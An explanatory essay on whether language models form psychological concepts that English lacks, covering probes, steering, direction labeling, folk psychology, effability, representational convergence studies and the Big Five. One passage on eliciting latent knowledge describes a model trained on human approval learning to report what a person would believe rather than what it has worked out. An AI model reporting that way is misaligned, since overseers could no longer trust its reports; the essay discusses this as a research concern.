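# Can AI models hold psychological concepts that human language has no words for?

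## Everyday psychological words and what a model computes with

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into long lists of numbers and compute with them. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to psychological facts about the people in the text, such as that a character is frightened or a customer has lost patience. Researchers usually give these patterns ordinary English names, such as "fear" or "frustration". But training does not force the patterns to match English words, so a model could in principle sort people and their states of mind in ways that English has no word for.

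*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) includes a dialogue in which someone stays outwardly calm while feeling desperate. An employee, Cameron, is passed over for promotion for the third time in two years, and the job goes to a less experienced colleague. When a coworker asks whether Cameron is upset, Cameron replies, "These things work out how they're supposed to."

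English has no single word for showing no anger when anger would be normal, though some terms come close. "Composure" describes the calm but doesn't specify which emotion one would have expected. "Suppressed anger" names the emotion but also implies that the person feels it, which an onlooker may not know. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that grows stronger in roughly these situations, and named it "anger deflection".

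### Folk psychology

Words like "angry" belong to what philosophers call folk psychology, the everyday scheme of beliefs, desires, emotions and character traits that people use to explain one another. It is also called commonsense psychology or belief-desire psychology, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) notes that some of its names refer to a narrower scheme than others. The wide sense, which includes emotions and traits, is the useful one for discussing language models.

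In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) argued that folk psychology is a theory whose laws everyone uses but rarely states. For example, someone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be, and someone who hopes for something is pleased to discover that it has happened. On his account, these laws also fix what the words mean, so "fear" stands for whatever state has those connections to wanting, hoping and acting.

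Churchland thought folk psychology was so wrong that neuroscience would eventually replace it. He granted that people use it to predict each other remarkably well, but objected that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or learning, and that it has barely improved since Sophocles. Many philosophers disagree. Some hold that we understand others by simulating them rather than by using a theory, and Daniel Dennett treats folk psychology as a stance that people take up to make quick predictions. We don't have to settle this dispute to ask about AI models. We need only the much weaker premise that the everyday categories are one workable way of grouping people's states and that other groupings are possible.

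### Words, concepts and representations

A word belongs to a language, as "anger" does to English and "Wut" does to German. A concept is a way of sorting cases. The concept of anger groups a shouting driver with a silently furious aunt and leaves out a frightened child. A representation is something inside a brain or a machine that marks a case as belonging to such a group, and that the rest of the system can use.

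A concept can exist without a word for it, since a toddler can tell an angry parent from a tired one before knowing either word. A single word can also express several concepts. "Afraid" can describe fear, but a shopkeeper who says "I'm afraid we're closed" is expressing polite regret. One representation can also correspond to many words. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a pattern in an earlier Claude model that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and also at a photograph of the bridge, so the pattern is distinct from the bridge's English name.

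Researchers who study how models work internally do not always use "concept" in this way. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a concept as a "human-understandable description" of some regularity that the model picked up in training. That definition rules out concepts that humans cannot describe, so it would settle the question without examining any model. To leave the question open, "concept" has to mean the way of sorting, and the description has to be a separate thing that may or may not exist.

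### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then go through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, brings information from other tokens into each token's list, so the list for "bank" can reflect whether "river" or "loan" appeared earlier in the sentence. The second, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a simple function that lets some results through and damps others, and multiplies the result by a second table. Both parts add their output to the list that came in, so a token's list is a running total that starts close to the token's dictionary meaning and picks up context along the way. After the last layer, the model converts the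 final list into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as a single token. Researchers can also average these numbers over a passage.

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token, and keeping track of feelings helps it predict text about people. As Sofroniew and colleagues point out, a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one. Training therefore pushes a model to represent something about emotion, but it doesn't separately push the model to store this in a form that people can read. Anthropic found that each concept was spread over many of the network's individual units, called neurons, and that each neuron took part in many concepts, so examining one neuron at a time reveals little.

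### Directions, probes and steering

Researchers usually deal with this by looking for directions. A direction in activation space is a fixed set of proportions across all the entries of the list, and how far an activation points along it measures how strongly the model represents something. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store meaningful properties this way. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recall its best-known illustration: in an early language model, the numbers for "king" minus those for "man" plus those for "woman" came out close to the numbers for "queen". They also note that the hypothesis holds in many cases and fails in some, so it is a working assumption.

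For example, if a model's activations had three numbers instead of thousands, the average activation might be (3, 2, 4) over stories about angry people and (1, 1, 2) over stories of all kinds. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 1, 2), a candidate direction for anger. Its length is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3, so dividing it by 3 gives a direction of length one, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

Now a new sentence produces the activation (4, 1, 0). To project it onto the direction, multiply entry by entry and add:

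4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 3

Another sentence produces (1, 2, −2), and the same sum comes to 2/3 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 0, so it scores 0 for anger while the first sentence scores 3. This calculation is a probe, which is a simple classifier or projection that reads a property off activations. The activation (2, 1, 2) also scores 3, even though it differs from (4, 1, 0), so this probe does not detect whatever that difference represents.

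Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Adding three units of the anger direction to the first sentence's activation gives

(4, 1, 0) + (2, 1, 2) = (6, 2, 2)

which the probe scores at 6. Subtracting three units gives (2, 0, −2), which scores 0. The remaining layers then carry on from the altered numbers, and the researcher compares the text that comes out with the text that would have come out otherwise. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge pattern and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

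Directions for emotions in real models come from much the same subtraction. For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over stories for that word, then subtracted the average across emotions. They measure a push as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. The push in the toy example is about 0.7 of the length of (4, 1, 0), which is large compared with the 0.5 they used in one experiment and the maximum of 0.1 in another.

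How strongly a concept registers in a model can depend on which layer is measured. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message from a cheerful user who had just taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and was no longer in pain. The dose was a safe 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. In the early layers, the two versions showed no clear difference along the direction for "terrified". In the later layers, where the dose had combined with the rest of the message, the dangerous version scored much higher.

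Reading a direction and steering with it provide different kinds of evidence. The same researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities, and compared the choices with how strongly each activity activated the directions for "blissful" and "hostile". The activations tracked the choices about equally well across layers, but steering changed the choices strongly only in the middle layers. So a probe can pick up information at a layer where changing that information has very little effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes three claims that each need their own test: that a pattern predicts the sentiment of a text, that steering with it changes the sentiment of the output, and that it carries the model's own decision about sentiment.

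Ronge and colleagues adopt a two-part test from Freiesleben for whether part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the output. For addition, the part must be active whenever the model adds, and removing it must make the model fail at sums it used to get right. The test is sensible, but the second half is hard to apply cleanly. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1, an openly available model, they found the same basic effects, but these depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

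### Where the labels come from

A label is the English description that a person or another model gives to a direction afterwards. The direction (2, 1, 2) was labeled "anger" because the stories that went into the average were angry. If those stories had also all taken place in offices, the same three numbers might just as well be called an office direction. A label also may not match exactly what a direction tracks. In the Tylenol case, the "terrified" direction responds even though the user is cheerful and nobody in the message is terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues read it as tracking how dangerous the situation is, which is not quite what "terrified" means.

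Their work on deflection provides a clearer case. To find a representation of inner emotion, they computed directions for the hidden feeling in dialogues like Cameron's, in which a character feels one thing and shows another. Then they checked which passages in a large body of ordinary text activated the directions most. For anger, they found people insisting "I am not angry" or "it's okay" where anger would have been natural. So they kept the directions unchanged but relabeled them as representing the deflection of an emotion rather than the emotion itself.

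Because there are thousands or millions of directions to name, researchers use language models to do it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure for neurons. GPT-4 reads snippets of text that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation. A model then uses only that explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on other text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Most scores were poor. Feldhus and Kopf report that about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that models tend to write descriptions that are too broad.

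A poor score has several possible causes. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did the work, suggested that a neuron may mix many distinct concepts or may represent one of the "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". GPT-4 may also have missed a pattern that a better reader could have described in plain English.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for telling such failures apart. It works on the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few active parts from a large learned dictionary. They point out that nobody has a list of correct meanings for these parts, so human experts compare several machine-written explanations with the texts that activate each part. The experts may find a fault in the part itself, because it responds to a jumble or splits one concept with another part at an arbitrary line, or in the explanation,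 because it leaves out a shared spelling pattern, topic or tone. The scheme has no category for a part that responds to something coherent that English cannot name briefly. An expert who failed to see what the texts had in common would probably classify such a part as noise.

A label for a model's concept can score badly because the label is wrong or because English has no word for the concept, and the two problems can look identical from outside. Someone can fix a wrong label by studying more examples and choosing better English. If the word is missing, no short label will fit, and the concept needs a phrase, a long definition or a new word. Before using a bad score to claim that a model has a concept beyond English, anyone making the claim has to rule out a wrong label and the possibility that the supposed concept is a jumble of unrelated things.

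Researchers disagree about whether to expect such concepts. Models learn from text that people wrote, and Feldhus and Kopf think a model probably cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data. Some researchers go further and expect models and people to converge on similar concepts. Others, whom Ronge and colleagues also cite, see no principled reason why the patterns in a model should make sense to humans, and suspect they may make less sense as models grow. The Cameron example does not fit either view well, because the behaviour is common in human writing but English has no single word for it.

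The remaining questions are whether learned representations can make psychological distinctions that English does not, and whether anyone has shown that they do. If any direction in activation space counts, the answer to the first question is trivially yes, because every direction sorts cases somehow and most match no English word. Answering yes to the second requires identifying a particular direction in a particular model and giving evidence that the model uses it as a concept.

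## What would count as a concept beyond human vocabulary

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model that sorts people's states of mind in an unfamiliar way. To decide whether this concept lies beyond human vocabulary, we have to ask whether it groups cases differently from existing words and how one person could convey it to another. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. Indonesian has a word for an older sibling of either sex, "kakak", and another for a younger one, "adik". The English words "brother" and "sister" divide siblings by sex, so "kakak" groups people differently from either, yet the phrase "older sibling" conveys it completely. English does have the word "red", but no description would teach someone who had never seen colour to pick out red things.

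English has no single word for "kakak" or "mother's brother", so both concepts are lexical gaps in English. "Mother's brother" only divides the existing category of uncles more finely, while "kakak" cuts across existing categories by grouping some brothers with some sisters. A cross-cutting distinction is more interesting to find in a model.

### Four answers to how a concept can be conveyed

A short phrase can often express a concept that has no word of its own. Before anyone coined "doomscrolling", people could have said "compulsively reading bad news on your phone". Many supposedly untranslatable words can also be expressed in a phrase. "Schadenfreude" means "pleasure at another's misfortune". English needs four words where German needs one, but this hardly matters, as Enos (2022) remarks in *Philosophy and Translatability*.

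Other concepts take a long description. Someone whose language had no word for "offside" in football would need an explanation of the opponents' half, the ball, the second-last defender, the moment when a teammate plays the ball and several exceptions. That explanation wouldn't fit in six words, but a patient reader can learn the concept from a page of text.

People need examples to learn some concepts. An experienced wine taster may reliably recognise the wines of one hillside but be able to teach this skill only by giving students many glasses to taste. Words like "flinty" help mainly those who already know the taste.

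People can't give an everyday example of a concept that they cannot convey at all, because giving the example would at least partly convey it. The closest case would be a system that sorts things in a clearly consistent way that nobody learns to reproduce, however many cases they study. Even then, a better teacher might succeed, so we could conclude only that no method tried so far has conveyed the concept.

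To test these answers, a researcher can give readers a description, have them sort 100 new cases, half of which belong to the concept, and count how often they agree with the model. Guessing would produce about 50 matches. If readers reach 95 with a six-word phrase, the phrase conveys the concept. If they reach 60 with the phrase and 95 with a full page, the concept needs a long description. If they still reach only 60 with the page but reach 95 with fifty sorted examples, the concept needs examples. The researcher should fix the word limit for a "short" description in advance. Otherwise, whoever is making the claim could change the limit after seeing the results.

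Concepts without a short description are also very common. Take twenty words that each apply or don't apply to a person, such as "angry", "proud" and "afraid". They allow 2²⁰ combinations, which is about a million. A concept can include or leave out each combination, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible concepts, a number with 315,653 digits. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields only 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, most of them nonsense, so almost none of these concepts have a short description. But almost all of them are arbitrary lists of combinations, and the lack of a description is interesting only when something uses the concept.

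A speaker could still define any of those groupings with the twenty words, by listing combinations joined with "or". But if a concept separated two people who were alike in all twenty respects, no phrase built from those words could capture it, however long, and the speaker would need new words.

### Katz's effability principle

The philosopher Jerrold Katz believed that any thought can be put into words. His principle of effability is that "each proposition can be expressed by some sentence in any natural language". A proposition here is the meaning of a sentence, which can be true or false.

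Enos finds Katz's support for this surprisingly weak. Katz appealed to everyday experience: people nearly always find a sentence for what they think, and when they don't, they blame themselves rather than their language. He also thought it natural that creatures with our intellect would have a means of communication to match. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that everyone has struggled to express a thought, and that Katz had no evidence that the fault always lies with the speaker. Formal languages do have limits. For example, propositional logic, which handles "and", "or" and "not", cannot capture an argument that depends on "all" or "some".

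Linguists have also proposed counterexamples from human languages, such as reports that Nez Perce has no way to express "must" and that Pirahã has no word for "all". All of these cases are disputed. According to *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, a single counterexample would refute effability, but nobody has yet produced one. Enos thinks the evidence is often hard to interpret and concludes that the question of whether all languages can express the same things is badly posed, partly because nobody can say precisely where one language ends and another begins.

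Even if Katz was right, his principle would be of little help to someone trying to describe a model's concept. It sets no limit on sentence length, and Katz allowed a language to add vocabulary where it falls short, so a concept that takes 400 pages to define or needs a newly coined word is not a counterexample. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that a long description may always be possible but still argue for new words. Katz's principle also covers only what a sentence can state, so it may not cover the taste of a wine.

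It is also unclear whether the principle extends to machines. Katz suggested that more intelligent creatures could use English to express propositions no human could grasp. But he argued that human language suits human thought, and Enos points out that this doesn't support a claim about thinkers with greater abilities.

Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, gives a quicker argument that anything someone can think about can be named. If Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence with that fact as its content, which makes the fact expressible. We could likewise call a direction in a model "xyzzy", and English would then have a word for it. But nobody would learn from the name alone which cases it covers. Pruss also notes that if people could think about a fact only together with two others, they might have no way to single it out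 for naming. Researchers would face the same difficulty with a pattern they could never separate from its neighbours in a network.

### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1973) asked whether an entire system of categories could exist that nobody could translate into ours. He tied conceptual schemes to languages, so that people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. He then asked what would make an untranslatable system a conceptual scheme at all.

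Davidson argued that nothing could show us we had met a totally alien conceptual scheme. If the scheme organised the world differently from ours, we would still have to recognise the same things in both arrangements, as we would recognise the same shoes and shirts in a rearranged closet. We could then translate much of what the other language says about those things. If instead the scheme fitted the evidence as ours does, it would have to be largely true but untranslatable, because Davidson held that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true. But he thought we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation, since to state the conditions under which a foreign sentence is true, we have to restate the sentence in our own words.

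Davidson's argument about partial failures of translation rests on how people interpret each other. An interpreter has to assume that a speaker is right about most things, and then make sense of the remaining oddities. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar kind of sailing boat, he probably uses "yawl" in his own way, though he might have made a mistake. Davidson held that no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to concepts rather than beliefs.

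Anyone who labels a model's directions faces the same choice. When the "terrified" direction responded to the Tylenol overdose, one could have concluded that the model mistook the cheerful user for a frightened one. Anthropic's reading, that the direction tracks danger, makes better sense of the model, but it is still an interpretation.

Davidson's conclusion was about what we could be "in a position to judge", so a critic can object that an alien scheme might exist without anyone being able to recognise it. That possibility doesn't help someone making a claim about a particular model, who needs evidence. Davidson was also writing about speakers who hold sentences true, so his argument may not apply to a model's activations, which are not sentences.

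His argument explicitly allows for small gaps. One language may have a simple predicate that matches no predicate in another, and we can understand the mismatch because so much else translates. Anger deflection is a gap of this kind. We can understand the direction because we already understand anger, promotions and what people say when they lose one.

### Shades without names

People seem to perceive more distinctions than they have words for. In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as shades we can tell apart (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nonconceptual Mental Content*). Most people can see that two very similar red chips differ, but have only the concept "red" for both. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, gives a musical example. When middle C and the F sharp above it are played together on a piano, a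 listener can hear the interval as either an augmented fourth or a diminished fifth without knowing either term.

John McDowell replied that we do have a concept for every shade, because we can look at a chip and think "that shade". The usual objection is that having a concept requires being able to use it again later, and people can distinguish shades side by side that they cannot recognise after a short interval. Kelly concludes in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* that concepts like "that shade" cannot in general capture what we perceive. Peacocke objects on different grounds that we can think "that shade" only because we already perceive the shade. Someone might hear a clarinet and think "that's beautiful" about its timbre before acquiring the concept of timbre. Settegast (2023) defends McDowell's reply in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, but acknowledges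 that most philosophers consider it inadequate.

The argument shows that people can tell apart far more things than they have established words for, but not that these differences are impossible to convey, since a paint chip can convey a shade. Most unnamed shades also fall within a named colour, so they subdivide existing categories rather than cut across them. If a concept has to be reusable, a shade that someone forgets within a minute doesn't count as a concept.

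A network's activations for two sentences will almost always differ somewhat, and most of these differences have no name. As with the two red chips, an unnamed difference alone is not enough. To count as a concept, a pattern has to recur across many texts that otherwise have little in common.

### Do trained networks converge on human concepts?

None of these arguments shows how often a trained network will form a concept that people lack. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, gave a reason to expect substantial overlap between human and machine concepts. Far from a system, a short summary of it usually contains all the information that matters. For example, to predict how a gas will affect the rest of a machine, one needs its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. The natural abstraction hypothesis is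 that these summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that many different kinds of mind and machine will learn approximately the same ones.

The idea also applies to psychology. If a colleague shouts at you on Monday, knowing that she is angry with you will help you predict her emails on Wednesday much more than knowing the pitch of her voice. The same is true for a model that predicts the emails, so it is useful for the model to keep track of her anger and discard details like pitch.

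The hypothesis allows exceptions. In one summary, Wentworth limits it to "most human concepts", and a model could learn all of those and others too. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* separates the claim that an abstraction is useful from the claim that it is the only natural one, and cites competing schools in science as evidence against the second. Wentworth considered the hypothesis empirical but thought researchers still lacked the tools to test it. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, treats the convergence claim separately from Wentworth's mathematical account of which summaries are natural, and criticises the programme's progress.

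Researchers have more directly tested a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. One reason to expect this, described in *The Platonic Brain* (2026), is that the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A further prediction is that better models will also come to resemble the human brain. If that is right, concepts foreign to people should become rarer as models improve.

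Huh and colleagues compared models on 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten others that an image model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption in a language model and counted how many of the ten were the same items. In symbols, the score for item *i* is

|N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / 10

where each N is a set of ten neighbours. If the two sets have two items in common, the score is 0.2. Averaged over all the items, it tended to be higher for more capable language models.

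Some measures of similarity, however, rise even for unrelated networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. Under many measures, longer lists of numbers produce more similarity by chance. And because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, deeper models have more chances to score well. To correct for both, they shuffled which caption went with which image, repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, and took a threshold that only about 5% of chance scores would exceed. The corrected score is

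(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, an observed similarity of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.10/0.80 = 0.125.

This correction removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations. For one common measure, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) then showed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and checked which links the models had in common. Better models also agreed more on these links, but much less on the distances. So models seem to converge on which things are related but disagree about how closely.

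In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, a photo of a car has few other cars as possible neighbours. In a collection of millions, the image model's nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions that mention the same make of car. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the collection's size alone can't explain the drop. Agreement between image and language models held steady only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, to about 1% of it. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

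I put more weight on this result than on the average trend because a concept without a word is likely to be a fine distinction. However, none of these three studies compares models with people, and language models learn from human writing, which is closer to human categories than photographs are. If the pattern carries over, people and language models should share broad categories such as anger and differ more in how they divide them. Koepke and colleagues also found that the fine structure within categories was closely similar across six language models. Many models could therefore share an unnamed distinction that is unfamiliar to people.

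Research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world, starts from a more pessimistic possibility. A model's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, may not match ours. For example, a model that guards a diamond might predict perfectly what the security cameras will show, but its internal description of the room might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is still there". If people then train it to answer questions in English by rewarding the answers that look right to them, it may learn to report what a person would believe.

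The failure could be less obvious with psychological concepts. Suppose a model tracks whether a customer is about to escalate a complaint and whether she has given up on getting help, but has no single representation of anger. If someone asks whether she is angry, the model has to translate from the concepts it has, and it may simply give the answer a human reader would expect. This suggests that a mismatch is possible and would be hard to notice, but it gives no reason to think that any particular direction is an instance of one. The convergence studies can't rule that out either, so each direction has to be examined on its own evidence.

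### The checks a claim must pass

Someone who claims that a model has a psychological concept beyond human vocabulary should be able to show four things.

1. The pattern is real. It has to recur in new texts by different writers and separate cases better than chance. A researcher who picks the best of a million directions should shuffle the labels, search the million again and compare the two winners, just as Gröger and colleagues repeated their search for the best layers. If many of the texts come from the same template, the shuffling has to respect that, or the result will look more certain than it is.

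2. The model uses it, which a probe alone cannot show. Changing the pattern should change the model's behaviour in the way that the proposed concept predicts, and equally large changes in unrelated directions should not have the same effect.

3. No existing word matches it. The candidates should include psychologists' technical terms and words from other languages, since a gap in English may be filled in Indonesian. The useful test cases are those where the word and the pattern would disagree. For anger deflection and "composure", one such case is a person who is calm when there is nothing to be angry about. A word that picks out the same cases counts as a match here, although philosophers sometimes draw finer lines. Peacocke treats "square" and "regular diamond" as different concepts because a person could rationally accept that a floor plan is one without accepting that it is the other.

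4. No short description matches it. Several people and models should try to write one within the agreed length, because one failed attempt may only reflect a poor describer. Fresh readers then use the best attempts to sort new cases. If a long description or a set of examples works where the short ones fail, the claim should be that the concept needs a long description or examples, and not that it is inexpressible. Anger deflection probably fails this check, since "showing no anger when anger would be normal" is only eight words long. It would pass if readers who relied on that phrase, and on the best rival phrases, kept sorting cases differently from the model.

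## How the study of people has revised everyday psychological categories

Long before language models existed, philosophers questioned whether everyday psychological words describe real states, and psychologists looked for better categories. Their work shows how far a well-supported category can differ from those in everyday English, and how much evidence it takes to establish one.

### Eliminative materialism

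Churchland's prediction that neuroscience will replace folk psychology belongs to eliminative materialism, the view that some or all everyday mental states do not exist. Churchland compares folk psychology to alchemy. Alchemists thought spirits gave substances their properties, and that the spirit mercury, for example, made metals shiny and able to melt. They had some skill with materials, but he thinks it came more from apprenticeship than from their theory. Chemists later could not match the spirits to the elements, because the two schemes grouped substances differently, so they dropped the spirits.

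Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, and they defend the concept of belief on that basis. Churchland objects that this defence could rescue any theory, however bad. An alchemist could have defended "the spirit of mercury" in much the same way, by saying that having it just means being disposed to shine, melt and combine in certain ways, whatever the substance consists of.

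Churchland also sketched what might replace beliefs. A brain's state might be a solid shape in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sentence the person accepts might be a one-dimensional projection of it. The sentence would carry some information about the state but omit most of it, much as the toy anger probe gave two different activations the same score. Churchland imagined people learning a vocabulary for these states and eventually giving up talk of beliefs even in daily life. He admitted that these scenarios lacked substance, so they illustrate a possibility but are not evidence for it.

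Stephen Stich reached a similar conclusion by another route in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, he argued that even a psychology that treats the mind as a computer should not classify mental states the way belief-desire psychology does. His best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who could say that President McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was dead. Stich thought that whether she believed he was assassinated depends on how closely her other beliefs have to resemble ours, which varies from one conversation to the next. That variation makes belief an awkward category for a science.

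Folk psychology could be badly wrong and beliefs could still exist. Physicists completely changed their account of light without concluding that there is no light. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes two ways a category can fail. Psychiatrists dropped demons because nothing in their explanations of strange behaviour resembles a demon. Botanists don't use the category "weed" either, but weeds exist, because the word groups real plants by what gardeners dislike.

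Paul Griffiths made the second kind of argument about "emotion" in 1997. He thought the word covers automatic reactions such as fear, more thoughtful states such as shame or jealousy, and patterns of behaviour that a culture constructs. These probably depend on very different mechanisms, so he proposed that psychologists study them separately. A model whose representations followed Griffiths' divisions would depart from folk psychology while tracking states that people really have.

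### Fodor and Dennett on successful prediction

Jerry Fodor defended folk psychology by pointing to how well it predicts behavior. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he imagined a stranger phoning from Arizona to invite him to lecture there the following Tuesday. If Fodor accepts, the stranger can be fairly confident that he will get off a plane there days later, a prediction nobody could make from the physics of his body.

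Fodor thought the explanation for folk psychology's success had to be inside the head, and he proposed a language of thought. On this theory, as *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* explains, believing that Clinton is a Democrat means standing in a certain computational relation to an internal sentence with that meaning. If he was right, scientists would find an inner part for each belief, and folk psychology would be roughly true.

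Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, agrees that folk psychology predicts behaviour very well, but denies that this requires matching parts inside the head. He illustrates this with a grid of 900 dots, printed as black and white bars with random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no digits. If only nine dots break the pattern, it is shorter to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Ten bits can specify any position in the grid, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the best code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, which still saves some space, but if half are wrong, the rule saves nothing.

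Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This allows for real patterns that people have never noticed, and he adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see some that we miss.

Folk psychology passes this test. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at them, but trying to predict it by tracing every photon and neurotransmitter would be hopeless. Dennett thinks this regularity in behavior could come from countless small processes, without any inner sentence producing it. Similarly, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, although the bird contains no statement of them.

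Dennett also argues that two different patterns can be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones each explain Ella's behaviour with a slightly different set of beliefs and desires. Both predict her well, and each treats occasional mistakes, such as wrongly expecting her to order the lobster, as noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs Ella really has.

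Two English labels for a model's direction could conflict in the same way, each fitting most cases but failing on different ones. Researchers have an advantage over Brown and Jones because they can steer the model with the direction and check which label better predicts the result. But Dennett's argument is a reason not to assume that exactly one label is correct.

Dennett disagrees with Churchland but grants that neuroscience will eventually explain some of what folk psychology treats as noise. He argues that a more accurate description can take so much effort that nobody would use it, and he offers to bet against a better general-purpose replacement for folk psychology. I find this the more useful standard for new psychological categories, which should improve predictions enough to justify the effort of learning them.

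### The lexical hypothesis and the Big Five

Personality psychologists took the opposite approach to Churchland and started from the dictionary. The lexical hypothesis is that people coin words for the differences between one another that matter most in daily life. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 English words that describe people. Later researchers shortened the list and asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on the remaining words. They then applied factor analysis, which accounts for the correlations among many ratings with a few underlying dimensions, called factors.

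Suppose that many people rate themselves as talkative, outgoing and lively. The correlation is 0.72 between "talkative" and "outgoing", 0.63 between "talkative" and "lively", and 0.56 between "outgoing" and "lively". If a single factor explains all three, each word has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two words is the product of their loadings. Calling the loadings *a*, *b* and *c* gives *ab* = 0.72, *ac* = 0.63 and *bc* = 0.56, so

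*a*² = (*ab* × *ac*) / *bc* = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

"Talkative" has a loading of 0.9 on the factor, "outgoing" 0.8 and "lively" 0.7. The factor accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation in the three ratings, which are the squares of the loadings. A psychologist might call the factor "extraversion". If "punctual" correlates with none of the three, its loading on this factor is zero, and a second factor will appear only if the questionnaire includes words related to "punctual", such as "tidy" and "careful".

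Researchers kept finding the same five factors in personality data: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. These are known as the Big Five, and researchers now also give Big Five questionnaires to language models. The factors revise everyday vocabulary only modestly. Neuroticism, for example, combines anxiety, moodiness and self-consciousness, which English speakers usually treat as separate traits, but it can still be explained in one sentence.

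A method that starts from words can combine them in new ways, but it cannot detect a difference that none of them describes. The choice of words also affects the result. When Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues compared studies of personality words in several languages, they found a sixth factor, honesty-humility. And because the words are the ones people use about one another, they tend to describe what an acquaintance can notice, which is why Dan McAdams called the result a "psychology of the stranger".

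### Dimensions and categories of emotion

Emotion researchers have also tried to reduce many words to a few dimensions. In 1980, James Russell found that 28 emotion words fell roughly into a circle when arranged by how similar people judged them to be. He called this circle a circumplex. One axis is valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and the other is arousal, from sleepy to highly activated. "Excited" is high on both, "calm" is pleasant but low in arousal, and "gloomy" is low on both. Researchers have since found a similar arrangement in language models' activations.

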